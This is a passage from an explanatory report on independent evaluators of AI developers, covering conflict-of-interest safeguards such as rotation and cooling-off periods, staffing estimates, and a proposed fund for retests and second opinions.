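Some safeguards against conflicts of interest would further shrink the pool of evaluators. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed barring evaluators embedded at one of them from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators might have to rotate between assignments, or wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors. They acknowledge that waiting periods could make it harder to recruit evaluators. They think excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical, so they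 rely more on disclosure.

The demand for staff grows quickly. As a rough estimate, if five developers each hosted six assessors (the size of Apollo's team at OpenAI) all year, the field would need 30 people. Adding a separate team of three to interpret the data from each developer would bring the total to 45. If everyone also had to spend one year away from this work after every two years in it, the total would rise to about 68.

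Having one colleague who is not embedded review each team's findings would be much cheaper. Charnock and colleagues suggest this safeguard where rotation isn't possible. In the same example, it needs 35 people before any rotation. The separation is weaker because the reviewer may share the evaluator's outlook and employer, and it does nothing about the developer's control over access.

The fund proposed by Kalkar and colleagues would keep a reserve for repeating tests and for second opinions from other IVOs, with published conditions for spending it. Neither the companies that paid into the fund nor the original evaluator could veto a review. Because evaluators are scarce, routine tests could stay with one body, while a second team might examine a finding that a developer disputed or a reassuring result about an especially dangerous capability. The conditions for spending the reserve would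 need care. Developers are more likely to dispute bad results than good ones, so a reserve used only for disputed findings would mostly pay for rechecking bad results.
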